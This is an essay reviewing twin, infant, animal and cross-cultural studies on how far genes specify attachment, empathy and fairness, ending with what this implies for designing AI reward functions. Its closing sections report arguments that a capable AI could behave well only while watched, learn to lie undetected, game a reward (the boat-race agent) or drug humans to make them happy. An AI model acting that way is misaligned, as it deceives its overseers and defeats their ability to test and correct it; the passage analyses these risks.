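Newer studies have measured the traits across their whole range. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) used parents' ratings of 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11 and 13,486 British twins aged 7. It estimated heritabilities of 51% and 59%, with little or no effect of the shared environment. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) followed 8,958 twin pairs from age 7 to 16. Heritability was 76.5% for the children's starting level and 43.6% for how the traits changed as the children grew up.

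These estimates are high for a social trait, but they are not fully independent. The 2005 study, Takahashi's study and Tomlinson's British sample all draw on the same large group, the Twins Early Development Study. Tomlinson and colleagues also had only seven questions for the British children, and the answers did not agree closely with each other.

Some researchers think that callous-unemotional traits mainly reflect a genetic tendency in children with little anxiety, but that anxious children may develop them in response to abuse or other hardship. Tomlinson and colleagues found partial support for this idea in two samples. In both, chance and experiences not shared with siblings had more influence on the traits of more anxious children. Genetic influence was weaker in more anxious children only in the larger sample. They did not test whether hardship was the cause.

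Adults show a similar pattern of many small genetic effects. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) is the first large genome-wide study of psychopathy. In up to 10,558 people, common genetic variants explained 12% to 14% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Many participants had mood disorders, and people do not always describe their own callousness honestly, so the exact figures may not apply to the general population.

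Many ordinary people carry each common variant, so high psychopathy scores come partly from unlucky combinations of normal human DNA. They do not require a missing piece of chromosome like the one that causes Williams syndrome. The human genetic specification therefore makes concern for others likely but does not guarantee it, since the same specification also produces a few people who care very little.

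The twin studies cannot show at which stage the difference arises. A callous child might have been born with a weak reaction to other people's distress, or the reaction might be normal at first but the child might pay too little attention to faces and voices to learn what sets it off. Genes could cause either problem and produce the same heritability.

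## How attachment, empathy and fairness develop

Twin studies compare people whose motives have already formed. Researchers test newborns and newly hatched birds to learn what a motive is like before experience has shaped it. They also follow children who grew up without something most children have, and compare children in different societies. The evidence for an innate core is good for attachment, mixed for empathy and weakest for fairness.

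### What newborns and chicks prefer

Newborn babies prefer to look at a pattern with two dark spots above a third, arranged like eyes and a mouth. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, researchers have seen this preference within minutes of birth, and newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also have it.

In *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011), Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues tested babies and chicks with the same kind of pictures. One was a colour photograph of a woman's face, and the other was a scrambled version with the same colours and mixture of coarse and fine detail. The 13 babies spent 78% of their looking time on the face. But they were one to five days old, so they might have learned the preference quickly after birth.

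The chicks had no chance to see a face before the test, because they hatched in darkness, lived alone, and had their heads or eyes covered before researchers handled them. On their second day, 29 of the 40 chicks went to the human face before the scrambled picture. The chicks also spent much more time near the face.

A chick has no use for a preference for human faces, so its innate face detector must be crude. Rosa Salva and colleagues favour the theory that it responds to three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. In earlier experiments, chicks approached a stuffed polecat as readily as a stuffed hen, and a hen's head mounted on a box attracted them as much as the whole bird. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists other simple cues that attract them, such as the colour red and things that start moving by themselves. Chicks also prefer a film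 of two hens moving towards each other to one of two hens moving back to back, according to a study cited in *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*.

Such a pattern, three blobs on an oval, fits on a 10 by 10 grid of light or dark squares, so it takes only 100 bits to describe. Specifying the wiring that finds it at different sizes and distances would take more, but probably still only kilobytes, judging by the small artificial networks described earlier.

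An early preference for looking at faces is not yet a desire to be close to anyone, and in humans it may not last. Most studies reviewed in *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* found no preference for still pictures of faces between one and three months of age, although the preference returned after about three and a half months. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* found reliable responses to faces in infants' visual cortex only from about four to six months, which supports the idea that the cortex needs experience with faces. A likely explanation is that an innate detector outside the cortex, perhaps in the superior colliculus, directs the newborn's eyes to faces, and the cortex learns from what the baby then sees.

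### How chicks become attached

In chicks, researchers can watch a crude preference turn into an attachment. A chick can come to prefer a conspicuous object after looking at it for as little as 15 minutes, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. The preference is stronger for objects that chicks approach spontaneously.

Byrnes proposed that a gosling's innate detector trains a separate learned predictor. Research on chicks supports this separation, since their innate preference for other birds and their memory of the object they imprint on seem to depend on different circuits. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews evidence that chicks store this memory in a particular part of the forebrain. Damage to several parts of the forebrain disrupts this learning, but Rosa Salva and colleagues report that none of the damage tested so far has removed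 the preference.

The experiments also show that an innate preference can need some experience before it appears. In one series, chicks began to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box two to five hours after running about, hearing a hen's calls or being handled by a researcher. None of these experiences showed the chicks what a hen looks like, so the experiences seem to have triggered a preference that development had already prepared.

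Chicks that had imprinted on a red box came to prefer a stuffed hen after later spending time with one, but chicks that had imprinted on the hen did not switch to the box. This does not fit Byrnes's sketch, in which the predictor permanently stops learning when the critical period ends. The innate detector seems able to correct an early mistake, at least for a while. This makes it safer to rely on a crude cue, because the first conspicuous object a chick sees need not determine its attachment.

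Human attachment develops slowly. Babies usually begin to protest at separation from particular people in the second half of their first year, after months of being fed, held and talked to. Babies who are born blind also become attached, so the sight of faces cannot be the only cue.

### Harlow's monkeys

In the 1950s, many psychologists believed that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this idea with rhesus monkeys taken from their mothers within hours of birth. He gave each of eight monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one.

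Both groups of monkeys spent most of the day clinging to the cloth mother. Those that fed from the wire mother went to it for milk and then returned to the cloth one. When Harlow put a frightening toy in the cage, the monkeys ran to the cloth mother, and many became calm enough to look at the toy from there.

Food therefore does not explain why a monkey attaches to its mother. Soft touch has a strong effect by itself, as it did for Dulac's isolated mice.

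But monkeys need more than a cloth mother. Harlow and his colleagues raised other monkeys in complete isolation. Those isolated for the first three months mostly recovered, but those isolated for six months or a year had severe problems with other monkeys, rocked, clutched themselves and hardly played. Some females that had grown up without mothers later neglected or attacked their own infants. In the early 1970s, Harlow and Stephen Suomi put six-month isolates together with younger, normal monkeys, which clung to them and tried to play. The isolates improved a great deal, so they had kept the capacity for social life but needed contact with other monkeys to develop it.

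### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

No one could ethically repeat Harlow's isolation experiments with children, but many children in Romania grew up in institutions with about 12 children to each caregiver. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers assessed 136 of these children at an average age of about 22 months, then randomly assigned half to foster families and half to the usual care. Random assignment matters because adoptive parents might otherwise choose the healthiest or friendliest children. Foster care hardly existed in the city, so the researchers recruited and supported the families themselves.

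Before the children moved, observers filmed each child with a favourite caregiver during brief separations and reunions. They rated the child's attachment from 1 (no sign of it) to 5 (fully formed), without knowing where the child lived. All the children from ordinary Bucharest families scored 5 with their mothers, but only 3% of the children in institutions did (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017, *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment*). *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005) found that the quality of care was the only measure that predicted how fully an institutionalised child's attachment had formed.

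*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* (Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2015) gives the results at 42 months. An avoidant child turns away from the caregiver at reunion, an ambivalent child seeks comfort but resists it, and a disorganised child has no consistent way of seeking it.

| Pattern of attachment at 42 months | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
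|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 17.5% | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| Avoidant | 24.6% | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Ambivalent | 12.3% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Disorganised | 5.3% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Other insecure patterns | 40.4% | 9.8% | 0% |

Foster care therefore closed about two thirds of the gap in secure attachment between the usual-care group and children who had never lived in an institution. The benefit was clearest in girls, with 63.3% securely attached in foster care compared with 12.1% in usual care. For boys, the figures were 35.3% and 20.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

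Children who joined a family before 24 months were more likely to be securely attached than those who joined later. Fox and colleagues regard this as evidence that timing is critical. But the children placed earlier had also spent longer with their foster parents by the time of the test. Some children had spent over two years with them and others only about one, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a sensitive period from that of time together.

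These children had food and shelter, and adults came and went around them all day, but most of them did not form a normal attachment. Attachment seems to require a few particular people who respond to the child again and again.

An interest in people may develop fairly easily, while a preference for particular people may require a steady caregiver. Some children in institutions were withdrawn and sought little comfort, while others approached strangers without the usual caution. Foster care greatly reduced the signs of withdrawal but only modestly reduced the indiscriminate friendliness. Poor care was also associated with withdrawal but not with indiscriminate friendliness. When the children were 54 months old, an unfamiliar adult came to the door and asked each one to leave with her. Children who had lived in institutions agreed more often than other children. However, willingness to leave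 with a stranger could also reflect poor self-control.

Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the foster care group was still coping better with everyday life than the usual care group, and that better caregiving accounted for part of the difference. By age 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had also moved to families, so the later comparisons probably understate the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

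The share of securely attached children also differs between institutions. In the studies that Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis reviewed, it ranged from none in a Japanese sample to 47% in a small American home with three or four children per caregiver and few staff changes. The children's ages and the tests varied too much for an exact comparison, but the American result suggests that the problem is the kind of care children receive rather than living in an institution itself.

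Children raised in ordinary families form attachments nearly everywhere. A 1988 meta-analysis by Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg combined nearly 2,000 observations of infants and mothers from eight countries. Secure attachment was the most common pattern in every country, and results varied more between samples from the same country than between countries. Most of the samples came from industrialised countries, and the test is designed for infants who are rarely separated from one main caregiver. That doesn't describe infants among the Efe foragers of the Congo Basin, where many adults hold and nurse the same baby. Culture clearly affects whom a child becomes attached to and how the child shows it, but there is no known society where children generally form no attachments.

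### Crying and comforting

Newborns often start crying when they hear another newborn cry. In 1971 Marvin Simner found that another baby's cry made newborns cry more than an equally loud artificial sound did. Grace Martin and Russell Clark reported in 1982 that calm newborns cried when they heard another newborn cry, but responded much less to recordings of a chimpanzee, an older baby or their own crying.

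Babies' weak response to their own crying fits poorly with Heyes's theory that they learn to match feelings. If a baby learns to connect crying with distress by hearing itself cry, its own cry should upset it most. Familiarity could also explain the result, since babies tend to stop reacting to sounds they have heard many times. Ted Ruffman and colleagues argued in 2017 that babies may react to crying simply because it is an unpleasant noise, and that there is too little evidence that they share the feeling behind it.

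The desire to relieve other people's distress appears later. For a 1992 study, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues had mothers record how their children reacted when someone was distressed. Between their first and second birthdays, the children increasingly hugged the person, offered toys or fetched help. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult repeatedly ran into trouble, for example by dropping a clothes peg and failing to reach it. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, although they received no reward or praise.

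By 18 months, children have had plenty of chances to learn that adults like help, so Robert Hepach and colleagues looked for signs of what two-year-olds wanted. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils returned towards normal whether the child or somebody else helped, but stayed wide when nobody did. If the children had mainly wanted credit, another person's help should not have satisfied them. This is some of the best evidence that young children care about another person's need, though it does not show how much of that concern they had learned.

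Early helping also seems fairly similar across cultures. In 2011 Tara Callaghan and colleagues compared children from rural Canada, Peru and India, and found that they performed mostly alike on helping tasks at about one year old. Three cultures are a small sample, and all the children had grown up with caregivers who helped them many times a day.

The Bucharest project studied children who had lacked such care. Fox and colleagues report that foster care reduced callous-unemotional traits in boys at age 12. Part of the benefit seemed to come from caregivers who responded to the boys' distress and from the more secure attachments that followed. Nobody has shown the same in girls. Still, the result suggests that caring about others depends partly on having been cared for, so an innate contribution to empathy may need much the same childhood conditions as attachment does.

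### Do infants prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment that seemed to show moral judgement in the first year of life. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a steep hill. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill, and proposed that infants simply liked the character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, answered this objection with experiments that separated the bouncing from the climber's apparent goal, and found that the climber's gaze mattered more. Infants preferred the helper if the climber looked steadily towards the top, which made its goal clear.

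Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. In a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, where one puppet helped another open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. If the true rate in Schlingloff's study were also 75%, 16 or fewer of 32 infants would choose the helper in only about one of every 500 such studies. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, had already failed twice to replicate the box experiment.

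The largest test was ManyBabies 4, run jointly by 37 laboratories on five continents and published by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues in 2025. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and got usable results from 567. When the climber was a character with eyes, 49.3% of infants chose the helper. When the climber was an object without eyes, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

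McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, write that the result is hard to interpret. The infants may have had no preference, the hill display may have been a poor way to reveal one, or the COVID-19 pandemic may have affected the babies or the testing. A single reach is a noisy measure, because a baby may grab whatever is nearest. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference by measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The experiment used a different scene, in which one character helps another with a ball, and the infants were slightly older than those in ManyBabies 4.

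A large study that follows a plan published in advance deserves much more weight than one with 28 infants. The preference for helpers in the original hill experiment was probably much weaker than it seemed, if infants have one at all at that age. Some preference may appear by the end of the first year, when infants have already seen a lot of helping.

The dispute also matters less for understanding how far genes specify empathy than the attention it has received suggests. A baby may like helpers only because it expects them to be useful, and one who cannot follow a puppet show may still be upset by a crying face. Evidence that children comfort others in their second year is more directly relevant to the wish to relieve distress.

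### Why rats free trapped companions

Rodents lack human culture and language, so any concern they have for one another must have simpler origins. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a companion trapped in a narrow tube, which the free rat could open by pushing a door. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 rats in control conditions, such as an empty tube. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats usually opened both and left some of the chocolate for their companion.

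The free rat may have wanted to end its companion's distress, but it may also have wanted company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues found in 2014 that rats became slower to open the door when the companion came out into a separate chamber, and faster when the two could meet. In the original experiment, rats kept opening the door even when they could not meet, but this could have been a habit from earlier releases. The free rat may also have found the trapped rat's alarm calls unpleasant and wanted them to stop. When Bartal's team later gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety, the rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly left their companion trapped. So the rats seem to have needed to feel some distress themselves before they helped, which a calm wish for company would not explain. This does not show that they cared about their companion for its own sake.

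In 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues reported a test that was cleaner because the rats gained no company by sparing another rat. Each rat could press either of two levers for food. Once it preferred one, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat next door. On average the rats then pressed it less, although some changed much more than others. They avoided the harmful lever even when it gave twice as much food as the harmless one, but not when it gave three times as much. This avoidance was stronger in rats that had been shocked before. It weakened when the researchers switched off the anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in sharing another animal's distress.

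The shared distress and the role of experience both fit Heyes's view that animals learn what another's pain means from their own. But rats that had never been shocked also avoided the harmful lever to some extent, which an innate reaction to squeals would explain. Either way, signs of another animal's pain can act as a punishment without the brain needing a concept of welfare.

The most informative result on genetic specification comes from rats raised with a different strain. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that white rats freed trapped white strangers but not black-and-white ones, unless they had lived with a black-and-white rat. The researchers then raised white rats from birth with the black-and-white strain. As adults, these rats helped black-and-white strangers but not white ones. The rats had learned which strain belonged to their group from the animals around them rather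 than inheriting this knowledge, much as a chick learns which object to follow.

### Children's objections to unequal shares

Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) used sweets to study how children react to unfairness. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat opposite each other at a device with a tray for each of them. One child could pull a green handle to accept an offer, which gave each child the sweets on their own tray, or a red handle to reject it, which tipped all the sweets into a bowl in the middle so that neither child got any.

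Children in all seven societies became more likely by middle childhood to reject an offer that gave them one sweet and their partner four. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda began to reject the opposite offer, four for themselves and one for their partner, more often than equal offers, and they did so at later ages. A dislike of getting less therefore seems widespread, but a dislike of getting more depends much more on where a child grows up.

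The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 that separates the two dislikes. If a person gets *x* and someone else gets *y*, the outcome is worth

*x* − α(*y* − *x*) when the other person has more

*x* − β(*x* − *y*) when the other person has less

Here α is how much the person minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. Rejecting an offer in Blake's game leaves both children with nothing, so it is worth 0. Accepting one sweet while the partner gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should reject it if α is greater than 1/3. Accepting four while the partner gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so a child should reject it only if β is greater than 4/3.

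Children who reject an offer that would give them more sweets than their partner seem to have a surprisingly strong dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β, which measures this dislike, is below 1, because anybody with a higher value would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead. Sympathy cannot explain the rejection, because the partner loses a sweet too. A sympathetic child would accept the offer and perhaps share the sweets afterwards. Children who reject it may be following a rule they have learned, or may not want to look greedy.

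*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* supports this interpretation. Children aged four to nine faced similar choices about sharing sweets with and without a partner opposite them. They rejected the smaller share more often if a partner would get the larger one, but they often rejected it even when there was no partner. Part of their reaction was therefore disappointment at seeing more sweets than they could have. They rarely rejected the larger share unless a partner was there. Adults also turn down some low offers from a computer, though fewer than from a person.

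Some of the children's objections may also come from spite, or wanting the other person to have less. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites an experiment by Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues that found evidence of spite in children's rejections. A child who gives up one sweet to take four away from another child makes the result more equal, but may not have been aiming for equality.

Children seem to notice unequal shares much earlier. Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville found in 2011 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult divided food unequally between two people, which suggests that they expected equal shares. But infants can expect something without wanting it, and by 15 months they may have seen many adults share food equally.

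### Bargaining in small-scale societies

Adults differ even more across cultures. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, play the same ultimatum game as the Swedish twins. University students in industrialised countries usually offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below 20%.

Average offers in the small-scale societies ranged from 26% to 58%. The lowest average came from the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon and rejected only one of 21 offers. The highest came from Lamalera in Indonesia, where whale hunters work in large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift can create an obligation to repay it.

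Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating outside the family. Individual differences within a society, such as age or wealth, explained little. In a later round of experiments, people who bought more of their food instead of growing or hunting it tended to share more equally. These are correlations. People may also have understood the unfamiliar game by comparing it to something they knew, which would support the idea that they had learned what kind of sharing suits each situation.

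Children seem to learn these local expectations gradually. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues compared 326 children aged 3 to 14 from six societies. When sharing meant giving something up, young children behaved similarly across societies. From middle childhood, their choices diverged and moved towards those of adults in their own society.

No society in Henrich's study behaved as though everyone cared only about money, so people everywhere bring some social motive to the game, though not necessarily the same one. A low offer can provoke anger, and a high offer may come from sympathy, concern for reputation or fear of rejection.

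### Monkeys, cucumbers and grapes

An innate dislike of unequal shares would be more plausible if other animals had it too. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female capuchin monkeys that could exchange a token for food. When both monkeys in a pair got cucumber, they nearly always made the exchange. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins like far more, the other monkey often refused to give up its token or eat the cucumber, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports of similar reactions in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

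The monkey may have compared its food with its partner's, or it may have seen a grape and been disappointed to get cucumber. To separate these explanations, experimenters put a grape in an empty cage, or held one up before giving both animals the less preferred food. Many of these experiments used only a few animals, and their results conflicted.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They used a statistical model that allowed the effects to differ between species, studies and individual animals. Its results are easiest to read as odds, the number of rejections for each acceptance:

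- When a partner got a better deal, the odds of rejection were about 29% higher, but the data were compatible with anything from a 3% decrease to a 72% increase.
- When the animal saw better food, whether or not a partner got it, the odds were about 67% higher, and this difference was statistically significant.
- When the animal saw better food in every condition, it made no difference whether a partner received it. The estimated change in the odds was almost exactly zero, with a range from a 32% decrease to a 41% increase.

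So disappointment explains the behaviour better than a dislike of unfairness does. Chimpanzees and capuchins, the most thoroughly tested species, showed no clear effect of inequity when Ritov and colleagues analysed each species separately. The estimates are uncertain enough that a modest effect remains possible, and the analysis could not include studies that used other kinds of task, which ruled out all the studies of dogs. It also lacked data from seven of the 30 eligible studies, though only one of those seven had reported a positive result.

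Another problem with comparing these animals to children is that refusal has different effects in their experiments. In Blake's game, a child who rejects an offer also takes away the partner's sweets, which removes the inequality. A capuchin that refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse, because its partner keeps the grape. Even a monkey that disliked inequality might therefore accept the cucumber. The meta-analysis is good evidence against the popular interpretation of the capuchin experiment, but weaker evidence that no animal compares its share with another's.

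Humans seem to differ from other animals here. Ritov and colleagues note that experiments with equivalent procedures found an effect of social comparison in people beyond that of disappointment. The difference could come from something innate that evolved after our ancestors separated from other apes, or from a better memory for who got what, combined with motives that already existed.

### Whether fairness needs an innate drive of its own

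The evidence for an innate core is strongest for attachment and weakest for fairness. Researchers have found attachment cues that work before relevant learning and similar mechanisms in other species, and a randomised trial has shown what experience must add. Reactions to cries and pain in newborns and rodents suggest an evolutionarily old, innate contribution to empathy, but it may only make another's distress unpleasant, without creating a desire to relieve it. For fairness, nobody has found a specific innate trigger.

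Some of this difference arises because researchers can hatch chicks in darkness but cannot raise children who never see anyone share. A motive's late appearance is also weak evidence against innateness, since sexual desire appears late and is not mainly learned. And a motive that evolved only in humans would not appear in monkeys. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out an innate drive for fairness, but it gives little reason to assume one.

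Other motives could explain much of the behaviour. Disappointment and envy explain a child's protest at getting less. Sympathy explains why children sometimes give sweets to a child who has fewer, but not why they would destroy sweets. The wish for approval explains why they avoid taking more in front of a partner. In 2014 Alex Shaw and colleagues found that older children were more likely than younger ones to toss a coin to decide who got the better prize. But in private they awarded it to themselves more often than a fair coin would have, so they wanted to appear fair at least as much as they wanted to be fair.

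Children's choices are harder to explain when they divide things between other people, because envy and greed play no part. Shaw and Kristina Olson asked six- to eight-year-olds to divide five erasers between two absent boys who had both cleaned their room. Most children preferred to throw the fifth eraser away, although sympathy should have led them to give it to one of the boys. In later experiments, children accepted unequal shares more readily if an impartial method, such as a spinner, had decided who got more. They may have been trying not to take sides, which would help them keep the good opinion of both people.

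Envy, sympathy and the wish for approval therefore explain most of these findings without a separate drive for equality. They also explain why a dislike of getting less is more widespread than a dislike of getting more, since envy doesn't depend on a local rule, while approval depends on what other people approve of. If this explanation is right, the genome needs little extra information for fairness once it has specified the other motives. Those motives still take information to specify, though, and Sutskever's puzzle about the wish for good standing remains unsolved.

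A useful test would give children the larger share of sweets when they are certain that no partner, parent or experimenter will know their choice. If children who had learned no strong rule about sharing still gave up sweets, the desire for approval could not fully explain their choice. Such children would be hard to find, which is one reason the question remains open.

### What an ordinary childhood supplies

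In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and his colleagues described some brain development as "experience-expectant", meaning that it relies on experiences that nearly every member of the species has had, such as seeing patterned light. They contrasted this with learning about things that vary from one life to another, such as the layout of a particular town. Attachment involves both, because nearly every surviving baby has had a caregiver, but each baby has to learn who that person is.

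Encoding a crude pattern instead of a detailed face can greatly reduce the genetic information needed. The three-blob pattern took 100 bits, whereas a greyscale picture of a face with 100 by 100 pixels takes 80,000 bits at 8 bits per pixel. The genome could not store the mother's face in any case, because the stored image would have to change every generation.

Children also ordinarily grow up among people who already have the motives they will develop. A parent who answers a baby's cries is acting on such a motive, and doing so helps the baby develop one. Harlow's female monkeys raised without mothers show that this process can fail in the next generation even when the genes have not changed.

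Childhood contributes something different to each motive. Attachment requires a few familiar people who respond reliably. Empathy can develop from occasions when the child and somebody else feel the same thing, and experience teaches the child whose feelings matter, as it did for the fostered rats. Children learn what counts as fair from the society they grow up in. A genome that specified an exact way to divide food could not have suited both the whalers of Lamalera and the Machiguenga, but a child who cares what other people think can learn the rules of either place.

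## Whether a short specification makes reward design easy

The estimates from DNA, program code and cell types suggest that tens or hundreds of kilobytes could specify the innate part of human social motives, which is usually less than a phone photo takes up. Byrnes, Marblestone, Turner and Pope all treat people as evidence about how a learning system could come to care about others. If a short set of rewards leads people to care about others, AI designers might be able to write one that does the same for AI. But a short set of rewards can still be hard to find, and the human one may work only in the conditions in which people grow up.

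### The argument from human kindness

The optimistic argument has five steps:

1. Most people care about some other people for those people's own sake.
2. Nobody starts life with a concept of a friend or a friend's welfare, so caring about friends depends on learning.
3. Innate rewards direct that learning, and a short description is enough to specify them.
4. A compact reward function can therefore make an intelligent learner care about others.
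5. Designers can find a reward function that does the same for an AI system.

*Neuroscience and Alignment* calls the human brain a "working example of a value-aligned system", which scientists can study without first settling the philosophy of value. Byrnes reasons similarly in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). People can be both good at science and kind, so he thinks some combination of reward function and training environment would probably make an AI both highly capable and compassionate.

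Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that researchers compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He would borrow the brain's way of teaching its learning subsystem without copying the brain exactly. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of these circuits might not carry over to an AI far more capable than any person.

Pope gave a further reason to imitate human development in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He said that people do not fully know their own values, so they cannot list them for a machine. He compared the problem to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it lacks the texture of the brushstrokes, which might turn out to matter. Training that resembles human learning might likewise reproduce parts of human values that nobody thought to specify. The host,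 Daniel Filan, objected that a camera gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails on this point, but said that no alternative to deep learning works well enough to serve as the camera.

The evidence for the first four steps is reasonably good, at least for attachment and some forms of concern, but it all comes from human brains with human upbringings. The last step assumes that designers can find a suitable reward function for a different kind of learner and will recognize it when they do.

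### How a short rule can be hard to find

A rule with a short description can still be hard to find and to check. Someone may have to try many candidates before one works, and it may take a lot of effort to tell whether each one does.

Suppose that one candidate in 2ᵏ is acceptable and that designers learn nothing from their failures. On average they will need 2ᵏ trials:

| *k* | Average number of trials | Time at one trial a day |
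|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.8 years |
| 20 | About 1 million | 2,900 years |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 3 billion years |

The value of *k* is usually smaller than the length of the rule, because many versions of a rule may work. If 2ᵐ of the *n*-bit descriptions are acceptable, then *k* = *n* − *m*. The 45 kilobytes estimated from cell types are 360,000 bits, but *k* could be far lower if most of the details can vary without harm.

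Nobody knows *k* for social motives. Thousands of common genetic variants slightly affect agreeableness, yet most people still care about others, so it is likely that many details can vary, though some cannot. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the programmers swap the two signs, the same program becomes extremely good at losing.

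How easy reward design is also depends on what designers would accept. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says he considers a wider range of AI motivations acceptable than Eliezer Yudkowsky does. For example, an AI that wanted to leave decisions about the future to a long process of reflection would not need exactly the right views about the future. But Byrnes expects most simple rewards to produce motivations outside even this wider range. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a system that plans effectively to get reward will treat "it's good if the human is happy" as a reason to drug the human.

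Feedback on partly correct guesses can make a search much faster. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 attempts. Designers would find a good reward function faster in the same way if they could tell when a candidate was partly right.

Even a very simple rule can take decades to find. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the rule that determines the output of each unit in a neural network. For decades most networks used an S-shaped curve, which transmits learning signals poorly through many layers. A much better rule is

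output = max(*x*, 0)

which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers took decades to discover it and adopt it widely, even though they could check it by training a network and measuring its errors.

Part of such a delay can come from neglect, and reward functions have received little attention. Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. A serious search might therefore make quick progress at first. But the example still shows that a rule's simplicity is a poor guide to how soon people will find it.

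### How to tell whether a reward function works

Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. In a well-known case, an agent meant to win a boat race learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups, because these also earned points. Anyone watching could see the mistake, and the designers could correct it.

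Byrnes expects this method to fail once systems can plan well enough. An AI that expects its designers to switch it off can prepare for that, most simply by behaving well while they are watching, so a caring system and a scheming one could pass the same tests.

The reward itself has a similar weakness. Designers can only penalise the lies that their reward function detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Training could therefore teach a system to lie in ways that avoid detection.

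Checking is even harder when successes are rare. Suppose one candidate reward function in 1,000 produces an AI that really cares about people. A test passes every such AI but also passes 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 11 will pass, and only one will care about people. To be 99% confident that an AI that passed cares about people, the designers would need a test that wrongly passes only about one uncaring AI in 100,000.

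Parents have an easier job than reward designers because a selfish two-year-old can do little damage, and adults have many years to notice the selfishness and try to correct it. They may not succeed, but the first failure is rarely a disaster.

### What evolution had and what designers have

Natural selection tested each set of innate rewards over an entire life, in the environment where it had to work. If the human line has gone through 260,000 generations since it separated from the chimpanzee line, with a constant breeding population of 10,000, there have been 2.6 billion lives. That many blind trials would be expected to find an acceptable rule only if at least one candidate in about 2³¹ qualified. Selection did much better than blind search because it kept partial successes and built on them, and it had been doing so in other animals for hundreds of millions of years.

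Most of those trials harmed someone, and designers could not accept harm on that scale. Designers also need the result to be kind, whereas selection favoured only whatever left more descendants.

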